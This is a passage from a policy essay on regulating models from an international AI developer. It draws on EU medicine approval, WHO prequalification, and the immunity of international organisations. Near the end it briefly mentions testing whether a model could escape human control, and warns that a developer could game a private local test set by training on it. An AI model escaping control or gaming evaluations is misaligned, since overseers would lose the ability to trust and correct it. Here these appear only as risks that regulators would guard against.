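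A single approval also does not guarantee equal access. The Council of the European Union acknowledges that innovative medicines are often unevenly available across the EU, even after central authorisation. Companies choose where to launch a product and negotiate prices country by country. The compromise text therefore lets a country ask a company to supply its market, and the company must then do so, within limits. A treaty that required members to admit a model should likewise require the developer to offer it to all of them. Otherwise small countries could lose the power to refuse a model and still have to wait for access to it.

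### What EU countries still decide

When EU countries accepted joint approval of medicines, they kept the power to set prices and decide which uses their health services will pay for. This limits how binding an approval is in practice, since few patients will receive an expensive medicine that nobody reimburses. If an AI treaty also left purchasing to its members, an outvoted ministry would lose control only over AI use by private hospitals and individual doctors.

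National liability law also continues to apply, so an authorisation does not protect the manufacturer from a patient's claim. A country can suspend a centrally approved medicine in its territory on its own if urgent action is essential to protect human health or the environment. It must give the Commission and the EMA its reasons by the next working day, and the suspension can last until the Commission reaches a final decision for the whole EU. The ministry could use a similar power if the model began sending heart attack patients home. It would find the power harder to use before deployment, when its complaint is that nobody has looked for errors.

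One exception concerns contraception and abortion. Article 4(4) of Directive 2001/83, the general law on medicines, preserves national laws that prohibit or restrict the sale, supply or use of medicines as contraceptives or abortifacients. A central authorisation is valid throughout the EU, subject to that exception and a similar one for medicines that use certain human or animal cells. The Commission's 2023 proposal for the new directive, set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)192*, retained the exception for contraceptives and abortifacients.

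The emergency contraceptive ellaOne shows the difference this makes. It went through the centralised procedure, according to its EMA summary, and in early 2015 the Commission approved its sale without a prescription. Most EU countries followed, but ECEC's *Update on UPA in European Union countries* (2015) reports that Hungary announced it would keep requiring prescriptions for all emergency contraceptives, citing patient safety. Croatia and Italy set a minimum age of 18 for buying the pill without a prescription, and Poland set it at 15. ECEC's *Access to EC in EU countries* (2016) reports that Malta had no dedicated emergency contraceptive on its register a year later.

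Poland has required a prescription for the morning-after pill at all ages since 2017. After President Andrzej Duda blocked an attempt to change this in 2024, the health ministry let pharmacists write the prescriptions, and around 800 pharmacies signed up, as Citeline's *Poland Empowers Pharmacists To Prescribe Morning After Pill* reports.

Hungary gave a scientific reason for rejecting a change that the EU's scientific committee had just endorsed. It did not have to convince anyone, because the exception depends on the type of medicine, not on the country's reason for restricting it. An AI treaty could reserve certain uses in the same way, perhaps sentencing in criminal courts or teaching in schools. Such a list would work best for moral disagreements that members can foresee. The ministry's problem is a gap in the evidence about one model, and reserving all medical uses to deal with it would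 give up much of the benefit of deciding together.

### Countries that lose the vote

The main objection to the second view is that people in an outvoted country would have to live with a risk their own government rejected, and could not vote out the governments that accepted it.

Supporters can reply that a treaty could require broad agreement, though a high voting threshold alone would not secure it. MacAskill's two-thirds threshold protects other members less than the EU's rule does, even though it looks stricter, because one country holds most of the votes. In the EU, an approval normally needs 55% of countries representing 65% of the population, and no country is large enough to pass or block a measure alone.

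An AI treaty could add a similar count of countries, so that investment alone would not decide the outcome. But a rule that diluted the United States' control might keep it from joining. MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he thinks the project is otherwise unlikely to happen. A stricter threshold would also make it easier for a small group to block a model that most countries wanted, which is the problem the second view is meant to solve.

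An outvoted EU country can also ask the Court of Justice to annul an authorisation. The judges will seldom replace the experts' scientific judgement with their own, but they can check that the Commission followed the procedure and gave adequate reasons. MacAskill's draft has no court, so to offer this protection a treaty would have to create one or give the job to an existing tribunal. It would also have to let a member bring a case without the council's permission.

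The comparison with medicines makes the second view look more workable than it would be for AI. EU countries accept binding approvals within a union that has a common court and an elected parliament that helps write the medicines rules. Members of an AI treaty might share little beyond the treaty. If EU countries would not accept a joint decision on contraception, a more varied group will probably want more exceptions.

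### The developer as its own judge

In the simplest form of the second view, the organisation that owned the model and earned money from it would also decide whether it was fit to release. With medicines, public bodies outside the pharmaceutical company decide whether it can sell them. The conflict of interest is particularly clear in the Forethought draft, which allocates both profits and votes according to equity, so the countries with the most say over a release would also earn the most from it.

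The draft partly separates building a model from approving it, since outside companies would do the building. A board of governments might also be more careful than a company's directors, because governments must deal with the consequences when a product injures their citizens. But the board would have chosen the contractor and paid for the training run, perhaps at enormous cost, so its members would find it hard to announce that the result was unusable.

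The best reply to this objection is an independent assessor, a separate body with its own staff, full access to the model before release, and the power to stop a release. Its task would need to be broader than checking that a model met the draft's definition of "safe", which covers loss of control and help with catastrophic plans, because a model that misread clinical notes could still meet that definition. The assessor's refusal should also bind the council. The Commission can depart from the EMA committee's opinion if it explains why, but it does not own the medicine it is deciding on.

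The EMA's funding would be a poor model for this assessor. Most of the EMA's money comes from company fees, and the Council of the European Union stresses the need to protect its impartiality for that reason. The EMA collects fees from many companies and doesn't depend on any one of them, but an AI assessor funded by fees would depend on a single developer. Members would do better to fund it through fixed contributions that the developer's council could not reduce.

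Finding qualified staff might be harder than finding the money. Under the compromise text, EMA experts with competing interests can submit observations on a medicine but should not take part in the decision. The Council admits that some highly innovative fields have few experts, and that many of them work on the products being assessed. An exclusive AI developer would make this shortage much worse, because after a few years almost everyone who had built the most advanced models would have worked for it. The assessor would have to train its own people on the developer's systems, starting well before the first release.

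## View three: international clearance, national approval

Under the third view, an international body tests each model for dangers that are the same everywhere. Its refusal keeps a model out of every member state, but each country decides whether its own hospitals, banks and schools may use a model that has been cleared. An independent assessor could be useful even if no country had to accept the models it approved.

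### Why divide the work

Testing whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent takes rare specialists, secret information and full access to the model, so it makes sense for one good team to do it for everybody. Testing the model on a district hospital's notes takes doctors who know the abbreviations, and the health ministry can find them more easily than an international body can.

Countries may also have good reason to reach different decisions from the same test results. Suppose a triage tool misses 4% of heart attacks. It would make care worse in a hospital whose nurses miss 2%, but it might save lives in a rural clinic with no trained nurse at night. A joint committee could write conditions for both places, as the EU does for medicines, but it would have to know what care each clinic offers without the tool, and national authorities are more likely to know that.

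The main practical objection to the first view is that fifty regulators would repeat the same expensive tests. Dividing the work would avoid that repetition. An outvoted country also would not have to admit a model that worried it, as it would under the second view. And a national regulator might catch a fault that the international body had missed.

A sceptic could object that national regulators will either redo the international tests, which would bring back the delays, or copy the result, which would add only a formal sign-off. There is evidence on both points from medicines, where the World Health Organization (WHO) and national regulators have long divided their work in this way.

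### How WHO prequalifies a product

Prequalification began with vaccines in 1987, according to a WHO fact sheet, and gives United Nations agencies and governments a benchmark for what they buy. It now also covers medicines, diagnostic tests and mosquito nets, among other things. By the end of 2025, nearly 1,750 products were prequalified or had an emergency listing, according to the annual report of WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026).

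A manufacturer applies to WHO with a dossier that explains how it makes the product and checks its quality, and sets out the evidence that the product is safe and works. Assessors, many of them from national regulators, review the dossier and send the company questions. Inspectors examine the factory and sometimes the research firm that ran the studies, and a laboratory may test samples. Once the company has corrected any faults, WHO adds the product to a public list of those it finds acceptable, in principle, for UN agencies to buy. WHO can later suspend or remove a listing.

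A full assessment should take no more than 720 days, with 270 for WHO and 450 for the manufacturer. In 2025 WHO met the overall target for 86% of medicines but only 50% of vaccines, although it prequalified just nine vaccines that year. Products that a trusted national regulator has already approved can take a shorter route. Researchers at Duke University and the Global Health Technologies Coalition analysed two dozen products and found that this route cut the average time from 17 months to six, according to the coalition's *New report credits WHO with reforms that accelerate access to health innovations*.

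### Why the national regulator still decides

A WHO listing does not make a product legal to sell in any country. Legal sale requires a marketing authorisation, also called registration, under national law. Leow, Hu and Hird (2023) found that prequalified products almost always need one.

National registration used to be slow. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* found that, for products WHO prequalified between 2009 and 2012, four to seven years typically passed between a company's first application to any regulator and registration in the last of 20 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. That period included earlier reviews in rich countries and at WHO, but part of the delay came from regulators repeating one another's work.

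In June 2012 WHO began piloting a remedy, the Collaborative Registration Procedure. WHO (2016) sets out the rules in Annex 8 of Technical Report Series 996. National regulators join voluntarily and can still decline to use the procedure for a particular product. The company sends the regulator the same technical dossier that WHO approved and permits WHO to share its findings. Within 30 days WHO provides its assessment reports, inspection reports and any laboratory results, including unpublished material. Each regulator normally names up to three officials who can download the files, and everyone who sees them must keep them confidential.

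The regulator then has 90 calendar days to accept or reject the product, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. According to a footnote, the regulator should decide within 60 days where possible. If a regulator misses the deadline without a valid reason, WHO can raise the matter with the regulator's head, but the annex provides no penalty.

WHO encourages regulators not to reassess what it has already assessed thoroughly. Regulators can confirm that the product is the same and then concentrate on questions that depend on local use. The annex's example is stability data, which show how long a medicine keeps and matter more in a hot country. By the same logic, the health ministry could accept the international body's weapons tests and examine only how the model handles local patients' notes.

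Under the annex, registration "remains the prerogative and responsibility of each participating authority", so a regulator can refuse a prequalified product, or approve it with different uses, doses or warnings. It must report its decision to WHO within 30 days and explain any such difference.

A regulator can also suspend or cancel a registration later, for any reason. WHO encourages but does not require it to consult first. The regulator must notify WHO promptly if the decision concerns quality, safety or efficacy, and within 30 days otherwise. Other regulators that registered the product through the procedure can then see the decision on the secure website.

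This duty to give reasons would be worth copying for AI. It takes no decision away from the ministry, but if the model misread notes in one language, countries with related languages would get an early warning. A government would also find it a little harder to pass off protection of a local software company as concern for patients, though it could still do so because nobody rules on whether the reasons are good.

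### How much time the procedure saves

By December 2025, 69 national regulators and the Caribbean Community had joined the procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines. WHO counted 198 new registrations that year and 1,712 in total, including those under related procedures for diagnostics and other products. Regulators registered 53% of the prequalified products within the 90-day target, down from 69% in 2024 and short of WHO's goal of 60%. They registered one vaccine, against a target of 35. WHO had only just restarted the procedure for vaccines, and that registration took 23 working days.

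In a related procedure, a trusted regulator such as the EMA supplies the reports instead of WHO. *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance* (Roldão Santos, 2025) shows that the median time to registration ranged from 76 to 131 working days between 2021 and 2025, including time the company took. Most national regulators told WHO that collaborative registration took 180 days less than their ordinary process. The saving is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the figure relies on the regulators' own accounts and companies may choose the procedure where they expect the fewest problems.

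Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV, offers a more concrete comparison. Zambia approved it on 4 November 2025 after 12 working days, and Zimbabwe approved it two weeks later after 18. Both relied on the EMA's assessment. South Africa received its own application in March, while the EMA was still reviewing the drug, and approved it at the end of October. Roldão Santos rightly presents the case as evidence of efficiency, but South Africa's slower review finished a few days before Zambia's because it started much earlier. A well-staffed regulator can work alongside the international body, while a smaller one can wait for that body's assessment and finish at almost the same time with far less effort.

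WHO also has a faster process for emergencies, called emergency listing, which lets countries speed up their own approval of a vaccine (WHO, 2021). Listing was also a condition of supply through COVAX, the programme that shared vaccines among countries. WHO listed two versions of the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on 15 February 2021 (WHO, 2021). Within 15 days, 101 of 145 countries had approved the vaccine or permitted its import, according to *Overview of Collaborative Registration Procedure* (Azatyan, 2022).

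National approval therefore need not delay a product that most countries badly want. The 15 days are weaker evidence of how carefully regulators checked it. Few regulators can examine a new vaccine in two weeks, and most presumably accepted WHO's judgement, which was sensible in a pandemic. A government under pressure to adopt a new AI model could likewise accept an international body's judgement, but with less justification.

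By August 2022, Azatyan reports, regulators had issued close to 5,000 separate approvals for about two billion vaccine doses. The AstraZeneca vaccine accounted for 2,061 of them, across 149 countries and territories. Several factories made that vaccine, and a product from a different factory can need its own approval. An AI developer that kept releasing new versions could create a similar amount of paperwork.

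### Regulators that can only copy

In 2022 more than 70% of countries had weak systems for regulating medical products, according to Azatyan. Only 56 countries, or 29%, had reached one of the top two levels on WHO's four-level scale, where level three means a stable and well-functioning system. By December 2025, 62 countries had that level or an equivalent status, about a third of WHO's 194 members. Mozambique reached level three in August 2026, according to WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (2026). Some of the remaining countries may have better systems than their status suggests, because WHO has not assessed them all.

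These ratings concern medicines, which regulators have had decades to learn about. Fewer countries are likely to have the staff to evaluate an advanced AI model. In countries without such staff, a mistake by the international body could reach patients unchecked, even if the treaty provides for national approval.

Outside funding can also limit a regulator's freedom. Leow and colleagues point out that prequalification is important wherever international donors buy the products, because the big purchasing agencies use it to judge quality. A ministry that wanted a different product might have to pay for it itself. If a development bank financed hospital software and funded only models with international clearance, it could have more influence over deployment than the national regulator.

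Still, the alternatives would be no better for a country that can only copy. Under the first view it would have the same power to refuse but no test results to guide it, and under the second it would have to accept the joint decision anyway. With a national approval step, it can at least act when its doctors report errors, and it can become more capable over time. In 2025 the group that assessed finished medicines for WHO had 31 experts from 20 countries, including Burundi, Namibia and Zambia. Those experts can take what they learn back to their own regulators.

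Neighbouring countries can also work together. In East Africa, joint assessments led to recommendations for 24 products in 2025, according to WHO, and each country then made its own decision. Countries that share a language could similarly run one hospital trial of an AI model together.

### Where the comparison with medicines fails

WHO does not make the medicines it assesses, so it loses no money when it rejects one. An AI developer that cleared its own models would have the conflict of interest that concerns supporters of the second view. A separate body would therefore have to clear them, although the same governments might still fund both that body and the developer.

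A country that rejects one prequalified medicine can often buy another, since several companies may make the same drug. If only one developer supplied AI models, a national regulator could have the same legal freedom to reject a product as a medicines agency, but would find it harder to use that freedom because the country would have no other supplier.

A medicine also comes with a list of conditions it treats, along with doses and warnings. Doctors sometimes prescribe outside the list, but those uses are still medical. A general-purpose model can do both medical and legal work, and no clearing body could test every use in advance. Language can also change how well a model works, whereas Annex 8 treats the language of a medicine's leaflet as an inessential difference, because it doesn't affect how the tablet works.

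Updates are the greatest practical difficulty. Collaborative registration depends on the product having the same ingredients, manufacturing process and specifications everywhere. But a developer can alter a model every few weeks, and can change its behaviour without retraining it, by editing hidden instructions or connecting it to new tools.

Changes to approved medicines already cause trouble. A company should send a change to national regulators within 30 days of WHO accepting it. If a regulator does not object within 30 days of receiving WHO's findings, WHO assumes it agrees. If the national version stops matching the prequalified one, WHO removes it from the list of products registered through the procedure. According to Azatyan, vaccine manufacturers complained to WHO that countries ignored this process and applied their own rules, while countries complained that manufacturers never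 submitted the changes.

WHO also has trouble keeping up. In 2025 it gave a first response on time to only 27% of the vaccine changes it had to review, against a target of 80%, although it did much better with medicines. Pilot projects in which regulators relied on one another's reviews of changes have cut approval from several years to less than six months in most cases. That is a large improvement for vaccines, but many AI models would be out of date after six months.

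Sharing the file could also be dangerous. A report on a tablet factory may contain trade secrets, but a report on how testers got a model to help design a virus could cause a disaster if it leaked. The clearing body could hardly send such a report to officials in 69 countries. It would have to give national regulators the full results on ordinary uses and only a summary of the most hazardous tests, which they would have to take on trust.

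### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. It would agree minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits its members' oversight of airlines and airports in a similar way.

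National regulators would keep most of the direct power. They would license large data centres, the companies that train big models, and the development and deployment of each model above a threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations. They would also control access to a model once it was in use. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could stop selling them advanced chips. A country too small to run its own inspections could ask the organisation to do them, but the country would still have to impose any penalties itself.

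This comes close to the third view because the international standards are a minimum. Countries might go beyond them as they do in aviation, where many add their own safety requirements for foreign aircraft to ICAO's. In 2015, the United Kingdom stopped all flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh airport in Egypt after an airliner that had just left there crashed. Trager and colleagues describe this as one country's decision, made within an international framework, that others could consider when making their own.

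But their plan assumes that many companies in many countries will build advanced AI. If a single developer had exclusive rights to build it, national regulators would have no other large training projects to license, and an import ban would have little to block. Certification could instead cover deployment. A country with a capable regulator would approve hospital uses on its own, while others would borrow inspectors until they had enough of their own. This would reduce the risk that careless deployment in one country lets a model cause harm in another.

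It would also let the organisation pressure cautious governments. A country could lose its certificate, and with it access to chips, because other members thought it refused too many models. To prevent that, the treaty would have to allow a country to fail certification only for protecting people too little.

Trager and colleagues also suspect that one national AI agency would work better than many sector regulators, partly because legislatures would struggle to write separate standards for every use. They mention this in a footnote and do not argue for it at length. The idea seems right for dangers such as weapons, their main concern, but less convincing for hospitals, where the health authorities already have clinical experts and rules about evidence.

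Another option would be a certificate for each model. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes two, one for the way a company manages its AI and one for the product. Accredited outside assessors would issue them, and regulators in different countries could accept the results, which would reduce duplicate testing. But WHO's practice of sharing full reports would be more useful to the health ministry. It might learn from a certificate only that the model had passed, whereas it could see from the report that nobody had tried the model on notes in the national language.

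### The Oxford-led Blueprint

The recent proposal closest to this view is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). It calls for mid-sized economies to pool their computing power, researchers and data so that they depend less on American and Chinese AI, but it does not propose a monopoly.

The economic argument gives some support to dividing the work. Training a model takes one huge, concentrated investment, however many people use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users in each country. It can therefore make sense for countries to train a model together and deploy it separately.

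The memo leaves the details of deployment to its endnotes. According to one, the partnership's members may determine specific deployment strategies, taking account of sovereignty, efficiency and how they want to use the models. According to another, the founding members can choose to license the models, run them centrally, release them openly, or combine these options. Abecassis and colleagues assume licensing, but only for illustration.

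These notes are weaker evidence for national approval than they may seem. Neither mentions regulators, and although the members could set their strategies separately or together, how to release a model looks like a joint decision.

Licensing would suit the third view well. If a hospital group ran a licensed copy on its own computers, the model would stay the same until the group installed a new one, and the regulator would know exactly what it had approved. The regulator would also have a local organisation to hold responsible. If the developer ran the model centrally instead, it could change the model for every country overnight.

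### The scheme applied to one model

Suppose the developer finishes the medical model that worries the health ministry. Before release, the clearing body gets full access and tests whether the model can help build weapons, break into computers or escape human control. If the model fails, no member may deploy it. If it passes, the clearing body prepares a common safety file that identifies the exact version, lists the tests by task and language, and records known faults. National regulators receive the file within 30 days.

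The ministry sees from the file that nobody has tested the model on notes in the national language. It keeps the model away from those notes for now, but has no reason to keep it out of everything else. Its country's national use list might look like this:

| Use | Decision | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters in a tax office | Allowed | General law only |
| Answering doctors' questions about doses | Allowed | Licensed staff only, with prompt reports of errors |
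| Summarising patients' notes | Trial only | Three hospitals, with a doctor checking every summary |
| Sorting emergency patients | Not yet allowed | Results of the notes trial, then a separate trial |

The list cannot name every possible use, so the country needs a rule for the rest. If every unlisted use needed permission, offices would wait months to do harmless things. A better rule would allow unlisted uses under general law, except in fields such as medicine, policing and electricity supply, where the regulator would have to approve each use first. A 90-day deadline would push the regulator to decide, but missing it should not count as approval, since an understaffed regulator would then end up approving everything.

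Updates would need a quicker process than the one for vaccines. The ministry could keep a private collection of, say, 2,000 local notes with the correct readings, and run each new version through it in a day or two. The developer should not see the collection, which it could otherwise use to train the model to do well on those notes. The developer would only have to give notice of a small security fix. New training, new tools or a clear change in test scores would count as a major update, even if the developer described it as minor. The clearing body would then repeat the relevant safety tests, and national regulators would review the sensitive uses again.

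While national regulators reviewed an update, hospitals would need to keep using the old version. If the developer switched that version off when it released the update, hospitals would have to use an unreviewed model or none at all. The treaty could require developers to support each version until national reviews of its replacement had finished, unless the clearing body found a fault too serious to leave until then.

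If the model later began sending heart attack patients home, the ministry could suspend that use at once and give its reasons to the clearing body, which would alert other members. If the fault affected every country, the clearing body could withdraw its clearance altogether.

Much of this depends on the developer's cooperation. It would have to open its models to the clearing body, keep old versions running and give hospitals access for local trials. A national regulator can normally order a company to do such things, but it might have no way to compel an international organisation.

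## Immunity from regulators and courts

A regulator can normally demand a company's test records, fine it for refusing and ask a court to collect the fine. Each of these steps could fail against an international developer, because countries that create an international organisation usually promise it immunity from their courts and officials. That immunity seldom covers the companies and hospitals that use what the organisation makes.

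### What immunity covers

An international organisation needs offices in some country. If that country's judges could freeze its bank accounts, or its police could search its files, the host would have more influence over the organisation than the other members had agreed to. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, gives a similar reason for immunity in its new draft guidelines on disputes with international organisations. Fife (2026), in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, explains that immunity protects an organisation's independent and effective functioning.

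The United Nations' 1946 immunity treaty shows what a promise of immunity usually includes. Nobody can sue the UN or seize its assets unless it waives its immunity, and a waiver that allows a lawsuit does not also allow seizure. Officials may not search its premises or property, and its archives are off limits wherever they are kept. An AI developer's archives would include its test results and incident reports. Losing access to these might hamper a regulator more than losing the power to sue, because without them it may be unable to tell whether a claim about a model's accuracy is false.

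An organisation with immunity can still have legal duties, even if nobody can enforce them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, distinguishes privileges from immunities in *Opinion 07/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025). A privilege exempts an organisation from a law, such as a tax law, while an immunity exempts it only from lawsuits and enforcement. A developer that had immunity but no privilege covering consumer law would therefore still break that law if it misled its customers. The breach could matter later if the developer waived its immunity or a special tribunal heard the case.

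The EDPB notes that international organisations have immunity only as far as their functions require, and mainly from their member countries. Unless its own law recognised the developer's status, a country outside the treaty could treat the developer like any other foreign supplier, and might find it easier to fine the developer than a member state would.

### Selling to the public: the *Jam* case

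The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Nearby farmers, fishermen and villagers sued the IFC in Washington, alleging that the plant had polluted their surroundings (Crowell & Moring, *Supreme Court Limits the Immunity of International Organizations*, 2019). The lower courts dismissed the case because they thought the IFC had complete immunity.

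The dispute was over how to interpret a 1945 American law that gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. Foreign governments could then expect almost complete immunity, but since 1976 people have been able to sue them in American courts over some commercial activities. The International Finance Corporation (IFC) argued that its own immunity had stayed at the 1945 level. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one, holding that international organisations have the same immunity as foreign governments have today (Kim, 2019, *The Supreme Court Rules in Jam v. International Finance Corporation*).

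The villagers still lost. A federal judge dismissed their suit again in 2020, an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2021, and the Supreme Court, which had already heard the case once, declined to hear it again. The 1976 law requires the commercial activity behind a lawsuit to have a close enough link to the United States, and the lower courts decided that this suit was really about how a plant in India was built and run.

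A claim over a misleading chatbot advertisement would pass that test more easily if the developer sold the chatbot to Americans, because the advertisement, the sale and the injury could all be in the United States. Under American law, whether an activity is commercial also depends on its nature and not its purpose, so the developer could not claim immunity on the basis of its public mission. *Jam* therefore helps American states that want to use their consumer laws, at least if the treaty does not address immunity.

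An organisation's founding treaty may, however, override the 1945 US law's default with stronger protection. That law also applies only to organisations that the president designates, and the president can limit the immunity of any one of them. Other countries have their own rules. In a report for the United Nations, August Reinisch, who leads the International Law Commission's work on the subject, has collected judgments that restrict immunity to non-commercial activities, but many courts still apply the founding treaty's immunity as written.

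### When there has to be another remedy

European courts have focused less on commerce than on whether an injured person can bring the claim somewhere else. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), a European Court of Human Rights case, the applicants were two computer programmers whom private firms had supplied to the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt. When the work ended, they asked the German labour courts to recognise them as the agency's employees. The agency pleaded immunity, and the German courts refused to hear the claim.

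The two programmers argued that this denied them their right to a court. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation. It accepted that immunity let the agency work without interference from individual governments, but it considered it important whether the programmers had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. They could have gone to the agency's own appeals board or brought claims against the firms that had supplied them to the agency.

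Under this reasoning, a patient harmed by the developer's model could ask a European court to set immunity aside if the developer offered no way to complain. The argument might well fail, because the European Court of Human Rights held in 2013, in a case about UN peacekeepers at Srebrenica, that the lack of an alternative does not automatically make immunity unlawful. The argument would not help a consumer authority collect a fine, because the right to a court belongs to people and companies, not to branches of the state.

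The International Law Commission's guidelines address alternative means. The commission adopted them on first reading on 29 May 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). UN member governments began debating the commission's report on 26 October, according to the United Nations' *Report of the International Law Commission*. The draft guidelines could still change before a second reading, and the final version will only be a recommendation.

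Under the drafts, states are to respect immunity, and organisations should try to settle their disputes with private parties and must provide suitable ways of doing so, which may include arbitration. Fife explains that the 1946 treaty requires this only for contracts and other private-law disputes, while the guideline is broader, following the aviation organisation ICAO's newer agreement with Canada. The means must be effective and must not amount to a denial of justice, but the drafting committee did not want to suggest that an organisation has to waive immunity or accept national courts. A dispute over a regulator's fine would probably fall under a separate part of the guidelines on disputes with states.

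### When an organisation's work counts as a business

The airline SAT refused to pay $3,175,953 in charges for flights between 1981 and 1985. Eurocontrol, an international organisation that coordinates air traffic in Europe, sued for the money in Belgium. SAT replied that Eurocontrol had abused a dominant market position by charging different rates for equivalent services. The Belgian court asked the European Court of Justice, the senior court within the CJEU, whether Eurocontrol was an "undertaking", the kind of body that EU competition law covers.

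In *SAT Fluggesellschaft mbH v Eurocontrol* (1994), Eurocontrol objected that, as an international organisation, it was outside the European court's jurisdiction. The court rejected the objection and applied its usual test, under which an undertaking is any body engaged in an economic activity, whatever its legal status and however it raises money. It found that Eurocontrol was not an undertaking, because controlling airspace is typically the work of a public authority. National governments set the rates Eurocontrol charged, and it had to guide every aircraft safely even if the owner had not paid.

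An AI developer selling a chatbot, by contrast, would probably set its own prices, cut off customers who did not pay and offer something that private companies also sell in less capable versions. Competition law might still treat the developer as a business only when it sells a model, and not when it does the research and training behind it. IPPT's *Acquisition of prototypes and management of intellectual property* (2009) reports that, in a later case about Eurocontrol, the court held that acquiring prototypes and managing the related patents was not an economic activity, because it did not involve offering goods or services on a market.

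The Eurocontrol judgment does not settle the question of immunity, because Eurocontrol had started the lawsuit and SAT raised competition law as a defence. *Arbitrating disputes with international organisations and some access to justice issues* (2024) points out that immunity does not stop organisations from bringing claims in national courts. If the AI developer sued a hospital over an unpaid bill, the hospital could probably argue in its defence that the developer had broken the law. But if the hospital sued first, the developer could plead immunity even for a plainly commercial sale, unless the treaty or local law made an exception.

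### The dispute over data protection law

Regulators have already had to ask whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to international organisations, because its text does not specify this. *The GDPR and International Organizations* (Kuner, 2020) sets out the arguments on each side. The GDPR treats these organisations much like foreign countries to which Europeans might send data, which suggests that it does not apply to them. The European Commission has informally taken that view, citing their immunities. But the GDPR lists several exemptions, and international organisations are not among them.

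Kuner finds the Commission's reliance on immunity unconvincing. In diplomatic law, immunity blocks enforcement without removing the underlying liability, and he sees no reason why international organisations should be different. He also notes that the GDPR is EU law, while immunity usually comes from individual EU countries, not all of which grant it to every organisation. An AI treaty would face the same complication. The CJEU could have clarified part of this in a case involving Interpol, but its 2021 judgment did not decide whether Interpol protects data adequately.

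The EDPB said in Guidelines 3/2018 that the GDPR applies without prejudice to organisations' immunities, which Kuner calls little more than stating the obvious. The guidelines add a point more useful to regulators, that anyone else subject to the GDPR must still comply with it when exchanging personal data with an immune organisation, including its rules on sending data abroad. A hospital could not lawfully pass patients' notes to the developer just because the developer was immune from fines for mishandling them.

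That rule gives the EU some influence over organisations it cannot punish. The European Patent Organisation, which grants patents and has 39 member countries, adopted its own data protection rules in 2021, closely resembling the GDPR. In July 2025 the Commission found them equivalent, the first such finding for an international organisation (*Joint statement by Michael McGrath and António Campinos*, 2025). EU companies and authorities can now send it personal data without special contract terms (Inside Privacy, *Adequacy Decision for the European Patent Organisation*). The Commission can withdraw the finding if the organisation's data protection standards fall.

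One weakness of the arrangement is that the patent organisation's data protection board gives only a non-binding opinion on complaints. The EDPB had asked the Commission to ensure that the board's powers were binding, or to consider further safeguards. Hospital notes are more sensitive than most of what a patent office handles, so a medical AI developer should face a stricter test.

Kuner also describes "soft enforcement", in which a funder makes GDPR compliance a condition of its money or a business partner writes it into a contract. He thinks organisations may find this harder to resist than a court order, because they can plead immunity against the order but can avoid the condition only by giving up the money or the contract. A sole AI supplier might be more willing than most to give up a contract, although even a monopoly would have trouble ignoring a joint demand from all of Europe's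 public hospitals.

### One fine, three ways of selling

Suppose a medical chatbot runs on the developer's model, and its seller advertises it as reliable in the national language although nobody has tested it in that language. The consumer authority finds the claim misleading and imposes a fine of €2 million. The treaty gives the developer full immunity and makes no exceptions. What the authority can do depends on who sells the chatbot:

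| The authority's aim | The developer sells access | A company sells it under licence | A hospital builds it into a paid service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the fine | Only if the developer pays voluntarily or waives immunity | From the company | From the hospital |
| Obtain the test records | Only if the developer agrees | From the company, if it has copies | From the hospital, if it has copies |
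| End the misleading claim | By request, or through websites and app stores | By order to the company | By order to the hospital |

If the developer sells directly, the authority can publish its finding and ask its government to raise the matter in the developer's council. It may also be able to act against businesses that carry the service. In cross-border cases, the EU's Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation lets authorities have online content removed, or access to it restricted, if nothing else would work and consumers risk serious harm. The developer could object that blocking its website is just another way of enforcing the law against it. A court would then have to decide whether the treaty protects the developer's sales channels as well as its property, and existing cases offer little guidance.

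A private licensee is much easier to regulate. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an authority can require a trader to provide evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as false if the trader fails to do so. The licensee could not excuse missing test results by saying that they were in the developer's protected archives, so it would have a strong reason to obtain them before advertising. If it sold the model under its own name, it might also become the provider under the AI Act.

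If the licensee tried to recover the fine from the developer, a national court would probably refuse to hear the claim because the developer is immune, and international courts seldom hear private parties' claims against organisations. The licensee should therefore insist on an arbitration clause, though a small company might not get one. The states drafting the treaty could also stop regulators from acting against licensees by extending the developer's immunity to its contractors. That would be hard to justify, because in *Waite and Kennedy* the possibility of suing private firms was one reason the space agency's immunity was acceptable.

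In the third version, a hospital charges patients for answers about their symptoms and repeats the developer's claim on its website. If the hospital is public, a fine only moves money from one public budget to another, so an order to withdraw the claim would achieve more. The data protection authority could separately order the hospital to stop sending patients' messages to the developer's computers if the transfer broke the GDPR. If the hospital ran its own copy of the model, the messages would stay on its premises, along with records of the model's answers that inspectors could examine.

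An authority can make the company or the hospital withdraw a false claim or stop offering the chatbot, but only the developer can retrain the model on the national language. The developer's immunity would therefore hinder a regulator most when it wants the model itself improved.

### Treaty clauses that would change the answer

The developer should keep some immunity. A court in one country should not be able to order it to hand over its most dangerous test results, or to switch off a model that hospitals elsewhere are using. These reasons justify immunity for the developer's facility and secrets, but not for misleading customers.

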